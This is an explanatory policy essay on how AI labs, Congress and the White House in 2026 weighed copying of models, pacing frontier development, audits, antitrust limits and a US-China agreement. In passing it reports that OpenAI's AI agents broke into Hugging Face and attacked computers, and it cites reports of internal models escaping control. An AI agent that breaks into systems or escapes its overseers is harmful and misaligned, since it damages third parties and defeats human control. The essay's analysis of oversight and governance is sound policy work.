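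Anthropic made the attribution itself, using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also evaded its restrictions, and three leading American developers disclosed such campaigns that February, according to Just Security. But the number of exchanges does not show how much an American model's answers improved a Chinese model. DeepSeek, the best known of the three Chinese companies, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges with Claude, though a small set of well-chosen answers might still improve a model a lot.

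Copying can be very cheap. If Claude's answers averaged 2,000 tokens, the 16 million answers would have cost the labs about $480,000 at $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model at the time. That excludes the questions and the resellers' fees. A lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars developing a model can therefore sell a good deal of what it has learned for a tiny fraction of that amount.

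#### Why labs release them anyway

Labs need the revenue from selling their models. Anthropic attributes part of America's lead in AI to the sales and investment that pay for American labs' chips. A lab that kept its best model private would have less money to train the next one, while its competitors would still be selling theirs.

A lab may also argue that if it held back a model, Chinese developers would copy a competitor's instead. This is partly true, since they have targeted several American labs, but they want the best source for each ability. Anthropic says the copying campaigns against it targeted the skills that most distinguished Claude from other models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had held the new model back, MiniMax could have kept copying the old one or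 tried another company, but it would not have had the same material to learn from.

Copying also takes time, and models lose their value quickly. If a competitor needs six months to catch up, a lab can earn most of a model's revenue before then and replace the model with a better one. A train maker that expects to sell the same design for many years loses much more when a customer learns to build it.

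The contract example needs one change to fit this case, because a train maker can sell a train and keep the blueprint, but a lab cannot sell a model's answers without letting customers see them. Suppose two labs could split a market worth 10 equally, and a release by either lets copiers take 4 from each. Each lab gets 5 − 4 = 1 if both release their models and nothing if neither does, so even two labs that trusted each other would release them.

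The answer changes when copying does more damage. Suppose each lab loses 7 from copying. If both release, each ends up with −2, and they would be better off if neither did. But either lab could get 10 − 7 = 3 by releasing alone, so both release. A lab with no competitors would also release, because 3 is better than nothing. It would hold the model back only if it lost more than 10 from copying. Having fewer rivals therefore does less to prevent copying than to protect a blueprint.

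Labs can reduce the damage from copying without withdrawing their models. Anthropic says it has strengthened its checks on new accounts, built systems to spot coordinated questions and begun sharing warning signs with other labs. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Many labs hide most of a model's written reasoning, although Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's. Anthropic has asked Congress to make clear that such copying is illegal, which suggests existing law leaves some doubt.

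A lab can also restrict who gets access, as Anthropic did for nine weeks with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's aim was to keep the model away from attackers, but the restriction also left anyone trying to copy the model with far fewer accounts to imitate or steal. Labs have much less reason to restrict access to an ordinary model when competitors are selling similar ones without restrictions.

Labs also leave most of the danger to other people out of their calculations. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the originals from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Unlike the train makers, a lab can therefore profit from a release that leaves the world worse off. For example, a release might earn the lab 6 after its own losses but expose everyone else to expected harm of 20.

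## Whether agreements or laws can bind every rival

A lab that gains 6 from a release that makes everyone else lose 20 has no reason to hold back alone. A limit that every rival had to obey would change that. A lab that obeyed it would not fall behind, so the competitive-loss claim would fail, and nobody else would be free to take the step, so the replaceability claim would fail too.

Governments have solved a problem like this before. In the 1980s a few companies made most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and each could say that a competitor would supply whatever it stopped making. DuPont, the largest, resisted further American limits but publicly supported international ones in 1986. The Montreal Protocol, signed a year later, set limits in tonnes and barred members from trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Eventually every country joined. In 2018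 scientists who measure gases in the air reported new emissions of one banned chemical, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and the emissions fell.

A common rule for AI would have to cover every developer able to take the restricted step, set a limit that someone can measure, include a way to detect cheating, and carry a penalty big enough to deter it. Most of this is harder for AI than it was for ozone-depleting chemicals. Capability has no unit like the tonne, and air sampling can reveal secret emissions of those chemicals but not a secret training run.

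To deter cheating, a penalty has to be larger than *G*/*d*, where *G* is what a lab gains by cheating and *d* is the probability that inspectors catch it. A lab that expects to earn $5 billion from a secret two-month lead, with a one in four chance of being caught, would have to face a penalty of more than $20 billion. California already has a binding law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state implements it will affect AI governance elsewhere. But the law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, and its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which would deter a lab much less than an order to withdraw a model.

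In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early common rule for AI labs. Labs would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and tell the other labs, which would pause similar work until the danger had been dealt with. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that a lab should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous abilities. They considered running the scheme through public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law. In 2026, the labs and Congress considered mostly the same options.

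### The July letter and the September essay

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. The letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

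Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a consensus that no lab could risk slowing down alone. If the labs really are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would cheat on a joint slowdown, so a rule needs penalties. Inspections might be enough in an assurance game, where each lab would comply if it knew the others would. The letter's signers seem to believe they are in an assurance game, since they asked for tools rather than punishments. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* similarly concludes from the letter that companies and countries would need a way to verify that the others were keeping to an agreement.

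Amodei proposed a plan on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps:

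1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check training as well as finished models, which addresses the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic promised to accept such evaluators whatever its rivals did, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. A month later METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). OpenAI and Google could therefore learn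 something about Anthropic's pace without revealing as much about their own.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said yes to the plan within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, and "Washington called it a hoax". Three heads of rival labs had now endorsed a slowdown, which is better evidence that they want one than anything they had said at Davos, where Hassabis hesitantly said yes to a hypothetical question. But endorsing a plan for everyone doesn't commit anyone until the others sign, and a lab that intended to race either way could have said the same thing.

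### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the leading American labs and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls. Each company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

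The accord covers the most important American labs, which no earlier promise about safety audits did. It sets no limit on how fast they develop AI and no penalty for breaking it. Its auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so a rival would not find out whether that company was racing ahead. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. In Li Gan's model, audits of this kind reduce the danger, but the labs then speed up, which undoes part of the benefit.

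The people involved in the accord disagreed about what it meant. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text allows for later laws or regulations. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the accord was still voluntary in December, but a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

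### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On November 30, Amodei went further and proposed five principles for a federal law. Parekh summarizes them:

- Companies near the frontier would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both training and release.
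- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier lab.
- A lab would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- A lab could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period, or "speed limit", is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14. During those 14 days, its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

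Suppose a lab must wait *w* days before using a new model that makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did. During the wait, the lab works at the old speed and completes research that would have taken *w*/*k* days with the new model. The wait therefore sets it back *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

| Research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days lost | 12 days lost | 18 days lost |
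| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days lost | 54 days lost | 81 days lost |

The wait sets a lab back only a little while AI contributes little to AI research. The setback grows as self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei most wants labs to slow down. But it can never be longer than the wait itself, so Anthropic's 14-day wait can set it back by at most two weeks per model.

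The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly shows how much rivals limit what Anthropic will do alone. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors and the race. Amodei has said that the 14 days may increase, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Anthropic also put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, even though no safety incident had forced it to. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The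 day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence against the belief that no lab can slow down alone. The company had gone public only that month, so investors could respond immediately by selling their shares. Instead, the share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how much the delay will hurt the company. Better evidence will come in 2027, when customers can compare Anthropic's next model with whatever Google and OpenAI have released in the meantime.

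#### Measuring the limit

A law would have to define "much more capable". If it named a benchmark, labs could train for that benchmark or stop just below its threshold. A lab could also improve a model in many small steps, none of which would trigger the law. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new metric, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Perplexity changes smoothly, so small steps would add up. But it mostly reflects pretraining and could miss what a model learns later by practicing tasks.

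Regulators could limit the computing power used to train a model. California's law defines a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which an inspector can check from chip records and electricity bills. But as methods improve, labs can build a more dangerous model with the same number of operations, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

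### Three proposals in Congress

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for a frontier AI law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Obernolte introduced a bill in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it required audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but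 none had reached a full House vote, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Because the license would apply only to public release, a lab could still race internally.

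The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a common rule on speed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on November 19, and a discussion draft followed. The act would place government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing office, limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow or how much the lab uses of the inputs needed for that growth. CAISI could require human oversight, and so forbid AI research that no human supervises.

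| | Limit on speed | Detection of cheating | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Asks for the tools to set one | Asks for the tools | None | A request to the US government |
| White House accord | None | Auditors who report to company boards | None | Signed, voluntary |
| Amodei's November principles | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and capability thresholds | Evaluators inside labs | Blocked training or release | An outline that Anthropic partly follows |
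| FRONTIER Act | None | Independent evaluators | Blocked models | Revised bill, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | None, but requires a license before release | Independent evaluators | No license, no release | Introduced in the Senate, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | The regulator can set one | Government evaluators inside labs | Blocked models and liability | Discussion draft |

The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law. By comparison, OpenAI took less than 13 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. A known starting date might also make the race worse for a while, because each lab would want to be as far ahead as possible when the limits began.

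Passing any of the three will be difficult. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects their leaders to push for a law but notes that the White House may be hostile. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy.

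### What competitors may agree to

Labs could slow down sooner if they agreed to among themselves, but American antitrust law makes this legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to release better models more slowly, a court might treat it like an agreement among manufacturers to limit output. A company can be fined up to $100 million, and a manager can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can also sue for three times their losses.

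That the agreement protects the public is a weak legal defense. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that the lowest bidder would design unsafe structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that the Sherman Act does not let courts ask whether competition itself is good or bad. Labs that share information about security flaws or agree on how to test models run much less legal risk, because courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition.

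Encouragement from the White House would not protect AI companies from antitrust law either. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that informal approval gave them no immunity. The AI companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They can probably discuss testing at those meetings, but promising to postpone the next generation of models until March would be much riskier.

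A law like the SAFE AI Act would remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a regulator's limit have not agreed on anything with each other. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors for national defense, which gives them a defense against antitrust suits. The attorney general has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to sue them, but customers could still sue.

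A lab can slow down alone without permission, so antitrust law does not prevent Geoffrey Irving's trial pause or Anthropic's delay. The antitrust risk begins when a lab bargains with its rivals over what they will do in return. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### Restricting one lab at a time

Until a common rule exists, the government can still restrict labs one at a time. Hashim and colleagues write in their account of the MONITOR Act that the Trump administration already in effect approves advanced models before developers release them.

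A decision against one lab could also restrain its closest American competitors, because they would have less reason to rush out a similar model if they expected the same treatment. Chinese labs do not expect that treatment, so they could offer customers a substitute wherever their models were good enough.

Deciding model by model whether to allow a release is a poor substitute for a rule that binds every lab. A lab earns nothing from a blocked model while its competitors keep selling theirs, and every lab can still train its next one. If officials act on what a lab discloses about its own models, the most open lab will suffer first and the others will learn to disclose less.

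### Whether the labs would write the rules for themselves

Critics suspect that labs ask for regulation because it would protect them from new competitors. In an opinion piece, The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, accused Anthropic of exaggerating real dangers from China to justify rules that would "cement the company's own market dominance".

The charge fits some rules better than others. A license requirement can keep newcomers out entirely, and large companies can more easily afford the lawyers and tests needed to get a license. A speed limit on companies at or near the frontier has the opposite effect because it slows the leaders while others catch up. FRONTIER's original version also put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. But any limit makes it harder for a newcomer to overtake the leaders once it has caught up, so a speed limit might protect the three leading labs from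 each other.

The objection that labs weaken the rules they call for has better evidence. In 2024 California considered a stricter safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, Anthropic also opposed it at first, but later wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company said it was not certain. The governor vetoed the bill. Companies have also profited from the fear of falling behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the data company Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

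Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it showed members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger had to be foreseeable, imminent and caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

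A regulator could not have used Anthropic's draft bill to pace development, because a model that speeds up AI research may not pose an imminent threat. Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it already was. Anthropic replied that the draft contained sensible policies it had publicly supported since June.

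Six weeks later Amodei proposed a much stronger law. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei may have changed his mind as Anthropic's AI sped up the company's research, or Anthropic may have seen that the next Congress would not accept the October draft. Either way, the bill a lab's lobbyists support and the clauses they try to remove are more informative than what the lab proposes in an essay.

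#### Who pays the inspectors

Anthropic's draft would have let labs pay the evaluators who judge them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. But a lab could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. New York garages passed more cars at inspection when drivers had other garages to choose from, and evaluators competing for a few large customers would have the same incentive to be lenient.

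*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a test of one remedy at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. For some plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by using government evaluators, while the accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

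The labs' lobbying is therefore a reason to distrust the rules they draft and to have someone else choose the inspectors. It hardly justifies having no common rule, because the labs would then set all their own limits.

### China outside the rule

An American law cannot bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, so it covers only some of the capable developers. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in developing AI, which is partly why its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

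A speed limit uses up a lead much more slowly than a pause does. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. The middle of that range is nine months, or about 270 days. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets American labs back 45 days per model. They could then train six generations before the lead was gone, even if Chinese labs did not slow down. The lead would shrink faster if Chinese labs also sped up, but Congress could then shorten the wait.

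Amodei also wants to protect the American lead with export controls. According to Mowshowitz, he backs the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. *America First* argues that the United States should go further and slow down alone, because no other country can produce a frontier model.

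Only an agreement with China would bind every rival. So far the US and China have agreed only to the dialogue that Bessent described. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China, announced in September during a Chinese state visit.

A hotline could reduce one danger of the race, even though it sets no limit and has no inspectors or penalty. If AI agents from an American lab attacked computers in China, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack by the US government, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But a hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

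During the Cold War, talks of this kind came long before limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents. They first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when each could count the other's silos by satellite. The treaty banning biological weapons, signed the same year, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for two decades. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors visited each side's bases, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles.

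AI development is harder for outsiders to monitor than missiles but easier than germ weapons. Satellites can find a large data center, but Epoch AI could estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger only roughly, and a photograph cannot show what the chips are doing. A US-China agreement would therefore need inspectors on the ground. It would probably also have to limit the number of chips in a training run rather than the model's abilities, because inspectors from a rival country can count chips without seeing the model.
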